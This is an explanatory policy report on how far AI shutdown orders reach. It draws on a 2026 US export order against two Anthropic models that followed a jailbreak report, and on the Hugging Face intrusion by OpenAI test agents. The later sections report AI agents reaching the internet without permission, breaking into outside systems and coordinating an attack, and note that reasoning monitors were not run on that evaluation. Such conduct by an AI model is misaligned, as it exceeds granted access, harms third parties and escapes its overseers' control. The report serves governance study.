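# The scope of AI emergency controls: which models, workloads and users a shutdown order reaches and which it misses

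## What decides how far a shutdown order reaches

A shutdown order is a binding instruction to stop, suspend or restrict an AI model, given by a government or by the management of the company that runs the model. A shutdown requirement is a standing legal duty to be able to stop a model, even when no one has ordered it stopped. Both apply only to what their wording covers, and that wording can fit the aim badly. In June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from two models made by the developer Anthropic. To comply, the company cut off every customer from those two models, while its other models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

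US lawmakers have proposed "kill switches" for AI, but Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, call it dangerously unclear what such a switch would shut off. The idea comes from factories, where one big switch stops every machine in the building, as Mark Nitzberg, who runs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, describes it in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026). A frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) instead runs in several places at once, under different companies and for different purposes.

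### Where a frontier model runs

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Each weight sets the strength of one connection in a neural network, a program that passes data through layers of linked nodes. To train the model, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and a second, lighter stage refines the result for particular uses. Anyone who holds the finished weights can run the model to produce outputs, which is called inference. Running a single copy takes only a small fraction of the machines needed for training.

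The developer is the first to run a model. Staff test its abilities and safety during and after training, sometimes with tools and a network connection attached. Many companies then use the model in their own business. This use by the developer's own staff and systems is called internal deployment, whether or not anyone else ever gets access. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that these internal versions, which customers don't see, often have fewer safeguards than the product. Some are "helpful-only" models, which developers train to comply with any request, and some can read the company's private code, change experimental code or start training runs.

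Customers use a model through an app or through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model. Both are forms of hosted access, in which customers use the model over a network while the weights stay on the provider's machines. The provider may be a cloud company rather than the developer. Cloud companies resell models on platforms such as Amazon's Bedrock, where the customer's account and contract are with the cloud company. Customers also have some control on these platforms. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, a product executive at the security company DigiCert advises firms on Bedrock to give each automated task its own identity, so that they can revoke its access separately. The developer, the cloud company and the customer can therefore each stop different things.

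Open-weight models are the hardest for a shutdown order to reach. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines.

How hard it is to stop a model depends almost entirely on where it runs. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, told Hall that a local cutoff is probably technically trivial ("You literally unplug a cable") but that a global one is almost impossible. In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, Maldonado (2026) argues that a power to switch models off applies fully only where a vendor hosts the model and keeps the weights closed, since only there can somebody patch, restrict or withdraw it. She argues that the most useful time to intervene with open weights is before they are published.

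### Three definitions and two limits

Whoever drafts a shutdown order has to decide which models, workloads and users it covers. A covered model is one that meets the definition in the relevant law or order. A workload is a kind of work a model is run for: training, evaluation, internal use, or service to customers. The order may cover all users, only foreigners, or only the customers of one company.

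The addressee and the trigger also narrow a shutdown order's reach. The addressee is the company or person the order binds, and a company not addressed may lawfully continue operating. The trigger is the event or finding required before anyone may issue the order, such as an accident above a certain size or a failed safety test.

These five terms are joined by "and". If M, W and U stand for "the model, the workload and the user fall under the definitions", A for "the order binds whoever runs the system" and T for "the trigger has occurred", an order stops a system only when

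M ∧ W ∧ U ∧ A ∧ T

holds, and one false term is enough to let the system run on.

A shutdown order reaches a model only if the case falls within every definition in the law, so broadening one definition doesn't make up for a gap in another. Suppose a company sells a chatbot and also keeps a stronger model on its own servers, where its engineers use it to write software. The stronger model breaks into a hospital's network. The law lets the government suspend any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, in any product or service, for any user in the world. It binds every developer of such a model and applies after any serious incident. The stronger model meets every condition except that it is not part of a product or service, so the government can suspend the chatbot for all customers but can't suspend the model that broke into the hospital's network. Lowering the limit to 10^24 operations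 would not help, because the gap is in which workloads the law covers.

Small gaps also add up. If each of the five terms covers 90 per cent of dangerous systems and the gaps are independent, the whole order covers about 59 per cent (0.9^5). If the gaps never overlap, it covers 50 per cent. It covers 90 per cent only if all five terms miss exactly the same systems.

The trigger also depends on somebody outside the company learning that it has occurred. Products leave traces such as complaints, press reports and tests by outside researchers, but internal systems don't. Kwon and Casper describe the problem as circular, because a regulator needs facts about computation, abilities and uses to establish that a law covers a company, but cannot demand those facts until it has established coverage. Their example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US federal bill of September 2025.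 It would let officials request code and even weights from any covered developer, but they would first have to know which developers to ask. A company could run a very capable internal model for years before a whistleblower or a public release revealed it.

### Ways of saying which models are covered

The simplest way to set an order's scope is to name the model. Nobody has to measure anything, and the addressee knows immediately what to switch off. But the order doesn't cover the next version or a rival's model with the same abilities, and lawyers can dispute whether it covers a copy that a customer has trained further. Naming therefore works much better for an order against a known danger than for a standing law.

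Most laws so far have covered a model if the computation used to train it exceeds a set limit, called a compute threshold. The limit is usually a number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), though a legislature can also set it in money. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 operations, and President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used 10^26. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that, at the end of 2024, around twenty models appeared to be over the European threshold and no known model was over the American one.

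Compute has real merits as a yardstick. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote at the governor's request, lists fairly authoritative methods of measuring it, the chance to estimate it before training begins, and the possibility that the operators of computing centres could check it from outside. The trouble is that developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of less training. Pistillo and Villalobos put rough numbers on several of them:

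- Building a model from an existing one, for example by distillation (training it on the older model's outputs), can save up to about ten times the computation. A model that would have needed 2 × 10^26 operations from scratch might then need 2 × 10^25, and drop below the American line.
- Enlarging a smaller trained model, in place of starting again, saves between 20 and 76 per cent.
- Spending 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation on each answer can usually make up for about 100 times less training.

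The last of these is the most awkward for a shutdown order, because the same weights can be fairly harmless on a laptop and dangerous in a large computing centre. Part of the danger therefore comes from the workload, which a limit on training computation does not measure. The threshold still has some value. Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report*, reply that training computation is hard to disguise and that, for any fixed amount of computation per answer, the model with more training tends to do better. They accept that distilled models are a real obstacle.

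A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) considers a threshold that moves with the largest model. For example, a rule could cover, for the next three months, every model trained with at least a tenth of the computation used for the largest model so far. This keeps the number of covered models manageable as the industry grows. But as larger models appear, older ones drop out even though they are as capable as before, which seems a serious defect in an emergency power.

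Defining models by capability comes closest to the actual concern. A law might cover any model that a test shows can find and exploit unknown flaws in software. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that test results exist only after development, so a model halfway through training has no score to compare with the limit, and that there is no agreement on which tests to trust. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use, which means a dangerous ability can go unnoticed until after release. A capability definition therefore typically covers a model too late, or misses one that scored poorly when tested.

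A threshold based on the developer's revenue or staff is easy to check and spares small firms the paperwork, but it measures the wrong thing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small firm can build a hugely influential model, and adds that even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may count as small by measures such as head count. The threshold could miss developers like these, yet it would cover a large, old company in another industry that is only trying AI out.

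The last common method comes from product law and covers a model once someone sells or offers it in a territory. It gives a regulator clear jurisdiction and a company it can find, but it misses any model that never reaches the market. The federal bill of September 2025 defines "deploy" as giving access outside the developer's custody, so its ban on non-compliant deployment, as Kwon and Casper read it, does not apply to a model kept in-house. The territory can also be as small as one state. New York's RAISE Act covers frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, which leaves a developer elsewhere some room to keep its internal systems outside the law.

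*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* and Weil and colleagues propose much the same compromise, which is to use compute as a quick first filter and then look at capability or some other measure of risk. That is sensible for duties that a company has months to meet. In an emergency, the second step takes up time, and someone must already have done the testing. It also matters who decides whether a model is covered. The California report describes an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies judge for themselves whether they were in scope, and a great many concluded that they were not.

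### Missing too much and stopping too much

A shutdown order misses too much when a system able to do the harm in question keeps running. It stops too much when it shuts off models, workloads or users that had no part in the danger. Reducing one error sometimes increases the other, as when lowering a compute threshold brings in dangerous and harmless models together. But both errors can also occur at once. The law in the hospital example could shut down a harmless chatbot but did not cover the model that did the damage. Adding internal use to the workloads it covered would have closed that gap without interrupting service to any customer. Weil and colleagues consider it entirely plausible that thresholds nobody updates would lead to the same double error.

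The two failures call for different remedies. To avoid stopping too much, drafters can use carve-outs, which expressly exclude a model, workload or user from a control. Weil and colleagues add lighter duties for some groups and exemptions that a company can apply for case by case. But any carve-out may also exempt something the order should stop. A research exemption, for example, could cover a company's most capable model if the company uses it mainly for research. For open-weight models, Weil and colleagues would allow a carve-out now, but only one that a regulator can withdraw if the risks change.

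A shutdown can also be more selective. Salesforce's subsidiary MuleSoft sells a tool that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) or a whole company account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Maldonado proposes that governments also use measures short of a full shutdown, such as putting extra safeguards around one dangerous behaviour while the developer fixes it, or limiting the strongest models to vetted users. But a provider that does not know who its users are cannot cut off only some of them, and existing rules have given it little reason to find out. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), both compute and capability thresholds determine what developers must do but leave largely open who may obtain the capability.

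### Eight test systems

Together, eight systems cover the places where a frontier model runs and the definitions that tend to fail there. The numbers stay the same from case to case.

1. **A flagship model that its developer sells as hosted access.** The weights, the accounts and the off switch are all with one company, and most drafters seem to have this system in mind. The usual risk here is stopping too much.

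2. **The same model served by a cloud company.** The model has not changed but the addressee has. An order that binds only the developer works here if the developer can make the reseller stop, which depends on their contract and on who controls the machines.

3. **A stronger unreleased model that only the developer's staff use.** Definitions built on sale, release or customers miss it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, records that experts had already pointed to such use as a potential legal loophole.

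4. **A model still in training.** It has no customers, no final test results and perhaps no public name. A compute threshold can cover it in advance, provided that planned computation counts as well as computation already spent.

5. **A model under test that acts on outside systems.** On paper this is evaluation, the workload that a drafter is most likely to exempt as a safety measure. In July 2026 research models that OpenAI was testing got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI's own products, by its account in Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch*, were unaffected.

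6. **A customer's derivative of the flagship.** A derivative model is one that somebody has made from another by further training, or has trained on its outputs. If it runs on the developer's machines, the developer can stop it along with the flagship. If the customer has trained a separate model on the flagship's answers, the developer may not know that it exists.

7. **Copies of an open-weight model.** The original developer is easy to address and can take down its own download page. It has no means of stopping the copies, and the people who hold them may number in the thousands and live anywhere.

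8. **An older or rival model able to do the same harm.** An order can stop the flagship completely, on every machine, and still achieve nothing if users move to this one. Maldonado would therefore have a government show, before it restricts a hosted American model, that the same capability is not already available in open-weight or foreign systems.

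## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Americans also lost access to both models within five hours, because Anthropic could not reliably tell American users from foreign nationals.

### From launch to cut-off

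Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model but have different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's defensive cybersecurity programme. The safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that block an answer when a request appears to seek help with a cyberattack. Selected organisations had been using an earlier version, Mythos Preview, since April.

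Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and a reseller of its models, raised the alarm. Its researchers had found a way of prompting Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards (a "jailbreak"). The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon told administration officials about this on Thursday night, that at least five other companies also called, and that officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. By Anthropic's account, the formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

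### An export letter without a list of buyers

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent the letter as an "is-informed" letter. Normally, US exporters use published rules, the Export Administration Regulations, to work out whether a product needs a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that in an is-informed letter, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the department that administers those rules, confidentially tells one company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction.

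The department has used such letters fairly regularly against sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Those letters concern specific buyers, and the exporter can comply by no longer shipping to them, whereas the letter to Anthropic covered every foreign person in the world.

The order formally imposed a licence requirement, not a ban. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Anthropic needed a licence to export the models, re-export them or transfer them within the United States, and would have to apply for individually validated licences. A manufacturer can do that for a machine going to one factory, but for a chatbot with users worldwide the requirement worked as a ban. The letter also threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to Reuters' *US saw risk of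 Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds that Lutnick cited:

- **Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018** lets the department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.
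- **Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations** lets BIS require a licence by letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military intelligence in certain countries, among them China and Russia.

Both grounds fit the order badly. The military-intelligence rule concerns a short list of countries, but the letter imposed a licence requirement on all foreigners. Mayer Brown finds no precedent for using the rule this way. The 2018 Act is broad enough to cover all foreigners, but it comes with an interagency and public notice process. Four members of the House from both parties asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process and, if not, on what authority he had skipped it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

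### How an order about foreigners cut off Americans

To comply selectively, Anthropic would have had to sort its users by immigration status that same evening. It already blocked users in adversary countries, but blocking by location was not enough because the order also applied to foreigners living in the United States. Checking passports would not have settled every case either, because the export rules' definition of a foreign person, as the Harvard Law Review essay summarises it, excludes lawful residents of the United States. A German engineer with American residency could therefore have kept her access, while a German colleague on a short visit could not. People don't normally give their immigration status when they sign up for a chatbot.

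Business customers made the nationality rule harder to apply. Hundreds of people may use Claude through one firm's contract with Anthropic, some without ever logging in. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points to API calls, models embedded in internal tools, autonomous agents and any other system that passes prompts along. A foreign contractor who checks in code may be using Fable 5 without knowing it if the firm's code-management tool sends requests there in the background. Anthropic sees only a request from the firm. To apply the rule, every business customer would first have to map its own staff and software.

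In the earlier formula, U stood for "the user is a foreign person", and Anthropic could not tell whether U was true. Serving a foreigner by mistake risked criminal penalties, while refusing an American carried no penalty under the order, so it was safest to treat every user as foreign. A fairly good identity check would not have helped much. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If 100 million of them were foreign, a check that stopped 99.9 per cent of those users would still let 100,000 through.

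A narrow order of this kind therefore needs identity checks to be in place before it is issued. Anthropic did not add them while the order was in force, and Fable 5 stayed off for Americans for all eighteen days. The company may have seen little point in building a nationality filter while it was negotiating to have the order withdrawn.

### Cloud copies, staff and an older model

The shutdown also covered the copies that cloud companies served. Amazon told customers, in a status notice reproduced in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), that Anthropic had asked it to revoke both models "for all users in all regions" and that every other model still worked. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Foundry platform and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot also lost Fable 5. The department had written only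 to Anthropic, so the order reached these copies through Anthropic's request to its resellers. Amazon had raised the alarm itself, so it was probably willing to comply. A reseller that disagreed with the order might have asked to see one addressed to it.

Unusually, the order also covered internal deployment, because it expressly included the company's foreign employees. Export regulations made this possible because they treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, a "deemed export". Axios reports that the company was affected immediately, because many of its foreign-born staff need the models for their work.

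The order restricted internal use only by foreign nationals. Anthropic's American staff could lawfully keep using both models for any workload, including work on the models' successors. Anthropic announced that it had suspended access "for all users" but didn't say whether that included its American employees. If those employees kept using the models, the most sensitive use continued while ordinary American customers lost access.

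The order also missed Mythos Preview. According to Techzine, the letter did not explicitly mention it. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* reports that some of the roughly 200 organisations Anthropic had let in kept their access. Cisco and the security firm Dragos confirmed that they were among them. But ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had been invited to join the programme and learned that it would no longer get in, according to Outlook Business. Techzine infers that Anthropic was deciding organisation by organisation with the export rules in mind. If so, the company was applying the nationality rule to a model that the letter did not name, and could do so because it knew each of these users individually.

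### The exemption of 26 June

Two weeks later the department began restoring access for selected users. A second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for the organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) puts the list at more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

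Under the annex, Anthropic no longer had to find out whether a user was foreign, only whether the user worked for a listed organisation. Employers already know who their staff are, so a Canadian analyst at a listed power company regained access without a citizenship check, along with her American colleagues.

This works only for a product like Mythos 5, with few customers, all known by name. Fable 5 did not fit that description, and the letter left it under the original restriction, so, oddly, the model with fewer safeguards came back first. Under the wording of the letters, a foreign engineer at Anthropic could use Mythos 5 again but still needed a licence for Fable 5, which is the same model with more safeguards. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) takes the continued ban as a sign that the government remained wary of making the underlying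 technology broadly available, even with Anthropic's added limits.

The list hurt foreign organisations most. About 200 firms had been using Mythos through Glasswing earlier in June, and at the end of the month Anthropic was still trying to restore access for its international partners. Semafor reports that European officials and other allies were frustrated at depending on decisions made in Washington.

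Limiting a model to trusted partners doesn't require an order, either. On the same day, at the administration's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners that the government had approved.

### The terms on which access returned

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. The next day, Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on its own products and promised to re-enable it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as quickly as possible.

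Neither side has published a full list of conditions, and Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) found it unclear which changes had persuaded officials. Anthropic's account contains several promises and one technical change, a new classifier that, by the company's figures, blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases. When it blocks a request, the older model Opus 4.8 answers instead. The classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging work more often.

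Anthropic also promised designated government partners early access to any model that materially advances capabilities relevant to national security, and to its safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release. It will tell the government about significant jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a common industry standard. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it has begun drafting a scale of jailbreak severity. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it enables, how little effort those attacks take, and how easily others could find it. Such a scale could give future orders a clearer trigger than this one had.

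None of the published terms covers identity checks. If the department sent the same letter again, Anthropic would apparently still have to cut off everyone.

The government also kept some influence over who could use Mythos 5 after the order ended. Nobody needed a licence to use the model after 30 June, but Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on which further partners, American and foreign, should have it.

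### Whether hosted access is an export

This assumes that the department had the power to act. Export law controls the transfer of goods, software and technology, but a person who types a question into Fable 5 receives only an answer. How far such an order can lawfully reach depends on whether that exchange exports anything.

BIS's own record suggests that remote use of a model is not an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that remote access to software in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Mayer Brown notes that industry has relied widely on these opinions and that they were still on the bureau's website in June. It also cites the Remote Access Security Act, a pending bill that would give BIS authority over remote access to controlled items. The bill suggests that BIS does not already have that authority, though lawmakers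 sometimes legislate only to remove doubt.

For foreigners inside the United States, the argument depends on the meaning of "release", since only a release of technology or source code can be a deemed export. The Harvard Law Review essay cites a 2016 BIS rule under which potential access to technology is not a release, and briefly seeing an item is not necessarily one. A Fable 5 user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code.

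The department's best reply is probably that access gives away the technology bit by bit through distillation, since foreign laboratories can train models on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that they do. The essay compares this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code, slowly and imperfectly, from the machine-readable version of a program, yet the rules expressly exclude that version from deemed exports. If the possibility of such copying doesn't make sharing a program a release, it is hard to see why it should make access to a chatbot one.

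The essay also discusses a suggestion by Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, that a single answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop some other controlled item. This avoids the problem over "release" because an answer plainly reaches the user. But the letter controlled the two models themselves and did not identify any item that their answers would help to develop.

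The critics' argument seems more convincing. If they are right, the order's lawful reach was nearly the reverse of its practical effect. Sending the weights abroad would still need a licence, and giving a foreign employee direct access to them probably would too. Export law would therefore cover part of internal deployment but not the hosted service that nearly everyone uses, which ordinary customers reach over a network.

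No court has decided the point. Legion LegalTech, an American company, sued on 23 June in the federal court in Washington. It was building Fable 5 into its software for drafting and managing legal cases. Some of its developers are in Canada, so even a filter that identified every user's nationality correctly would have cut off part of its team. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the complaint as claiming a contractual right to use the model. Legion also argued that the order exceeded the department's statutory powers. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports its further argument that no existing export classification covers access to cloud-hosted models.

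Legion dropped the suit once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. The suit therefore did not settle whether the department had the power it had claimed. Congress has taken up the subject in the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that cites the episode.

Mayer Brown describes a tidier way to use export law, assuming that law applies at all. BIS could publish a control in a holding category for new technologies, with technical parameters that apply to every developer. The control would cover models based on what they can do, and rival developers would know in advance whether it covered theirs.

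### Whether other models could do the same

Anthropic's main objection was that the order stopped a capability that remained freely available elsewhere. When Anthropic later tested this, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, all found the same vulnerabilities that Amazon had reported Fable 5 finding. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small and much weaker Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit.

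These are Anthropic's own tests, but the company had some outside support. Anthropic had shown the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, and she told Axios that the researchers had asked what ordinary defenders would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter backing Anthropic.

Only parts of the government's case are public. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get hold of the models. Officials told Axios that the jailbreak had alarmed them, that the models had to stay locked until the government had hardened its own national security systems, and that no other model was a comparable threat because none surpassed the level Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking also blamed Anthropic for not taking the report seriously. *How a warning from Amazon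 led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) lists worries about unauthorised Chinese access among the reported reasons, and Semafor reports that officials thought some of Anthropic's partners were too close to China. Just Security mentions another explanation, that the administration singled Anthropic out because of the company's earlier dispute with the Pentagon, but public evidence doesn't settle whether this is true.

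The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Anthropic compared what the jailbroken Fable 5 had done with what other models could do, and on that comparison the order achieved nothing. The officials appear to have been worried about what Fable 5 might do if its safeguards failed more badly, since the underlying model was Mythos 5. Anthropic replies that its classifiers deliberately block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that Amazon's technique unlocked only requests within that margin. Anthropic had found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of dangerous abilities, but its statement of 12 June conceded that somebody would probably find one eventually. The officials' worry was therefore reasonable, though Amazon's report was weak evidence that anyone had found such a jailbreak yet.

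Nationality was a poor way to define the order's scope in either case. A jailbreak works for anyone who types it, and a foreign intelligence service can use an American's account. If Anthropic had been able to apply the order as written, American criminals would have kept access to a model the government believed was unsafe. The wider shutdown dealt with that risk, but only because the company could not comply more narrowly.

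### Results for the eight test systems

The order did not define workloads. Whether it covered a use depended only on whether that use gave a foreign person access. Safety testing was not exempt, so the UK's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, would have needed a licence to continue, while an American tester at Anthropic would not have needed one.

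| Test system | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Flagship sold as hosted access | Reached, and stopped too much | Anthropic could not separate foreigners, so Americans lost access as well |
| 2. The same model on a cloud service | Reached indirectly | Amazon revoked access at Anthropic's request |
| 3. Stronger unreleased internal model | Missed | The letter named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5; even for those, it barred only foreign staff |
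| 4. Model still in training | Missed | The letter did not name one |
| 5. Model under test on outside systems | Missed, except for foreign testers of the two named models | The test was who had access, whatever the model was doing |
| 6. Customer's derivative | Undecided | A product that called Fable 5 over the network stopped working; the letter's wording left open whether a separate model trained on its answers was covered |
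| 7. Open-weight copies | Untested | Anthropic had kept the weights closed, and the export rules exempt some widely disseminated software |
| 8. Older or rival model | Missed | Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 stayed available, as did Mythos Preview for some organisations |

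## The Hugging Face intrusion and the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

The June order classified people by nationality and did not define workloads. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face. No government ordered a stop, but OpenAI and Anthropic halted parts of their own work. Both chose what to halt mainly by workload, stopping certain training runs, tests and uses of a model with tools. Because each company was giving orders to its own staff, it could stop internal work that the Commerce Department's letter did not mention.

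### An intrusion that began in a test

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models ran as agents, with fewer safeguards than the versions customers use and without permission to use the internet. They reached the internet anyway and searched other companies' systems for the answers to the test. On 11 July they got into Hugging Face's systems, where they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data. METR, a research group that tests AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

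Most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI calls Internal Model 1, or IM1. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, played a smaller part. In July, OpenAI described IM1 as a more capable "pre-release" model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In August it called IM1 an internal-only research model, comparable in scale to Sol and never intended for the public. The change matters because a legal definition based on release would eventually cover a pre-release model, but would never cover IM1 as OpenAI described it in August.

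Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement. It knew that an autonomous agent was responsible but not whose it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI received an internal security alert on 19 July, connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. Nine days passed between the first entry and the discovery of its source.

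In late May, before the intrusion, an OpenAI team saw agents use the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such warnings. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some of them could have prompted an earlier response (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

By 16 July the trigger for an emergency order had occurred, but until 20 July nobody knew who should receive the order, so even a government with the power to stop any model in the world could not have addressed one.

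### Why cutting off customers would not have helped

Even if an official had guessed correctly on 16 July and ordered OpenAI to cut off all its customers, the order would not have affected the test. The agents were by then working their way through OpenAI's own research network, and they continued until 19 July. None of them belonged to a customer, and the incident did not affect OpenAI's products.

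An order naming GPT-5.6 Sol would have done little better. If it covered every use of Sol, it would have stopped some of the agents and cut off all of Sol's customers. It would still have missed the model that did most of the damage, which had no public name.

The danger also depended on how OpenAI was running the models. After the incident, the company measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same evaluation. Adding the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It ran them on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on this evaluation. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Both findings are OpenAI's own and were made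 in hindsight, but they suggest that the same weights can be much riskier in a test than in a product.

Other evaluations went wrong too. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. An outside company's test environment had been open to the internet by mistake. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations and reports that neither had noticed the access. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute described a test in which it had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions online. OpenAI disclosed incidents of its own in tests run by outsiders, including the institute.

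There are good reasons to expect trouble in this kind of evaluation. Evaluators deliberately remove safeguards to see what the model can do without them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that cyber evaluations favour persistence and creative ways round obstacles, and that evaluators run them many thousands of times. Some tasks may also have no solution. OpenAI's test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* also points out that models still in development may not have finished their safety training.

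The AI Kill Switch Act nonetheless excludes structured testing, although in July it was the evaluation that did the harm.

### OpenAI's stops in July and August

OpenAI's response is usually described as a two-week pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and its later account of the incident describe several stops, each with a different scope:

- **Tool use in research.** Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever the run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then decided workload by workload what could resume.
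- **IM1.** OpenAI quarantined the model's weights. This was the only stop aimed at one model for what it had done.
- **Reinforcement learning on future products.** For two weeks, OpenAI paused this training on its "latest models intended for deployment". In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks and a grading system rewards good results, which makes similar behaviour more likely.
- **The largest planned RL run.** OpenAI held this back while it trained and tested at a smaller scale. It started the run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

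The two-week pause applied only to models that OpenAI intended to deploy, which did not include IM1. If the same rule had been in force in May, when OpenAI began training IM1 and other research models, their training could have continued. In July, the quarantine and the stop on tool use covered much of this gap. But limiting a pause to models "intended for deployment" has the same weakness as a legal definition based on release.

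Customers kept their service throughout. The technology site tbreak noted that OpenAI's regional service in the United Arab Emirates kept running GPT-5.2, and that the pause would affect customers only by delaying new models. OpenAI's announcement did not mention pretraining, the long first stage of training, so the two-week pause apparently did not cover it.

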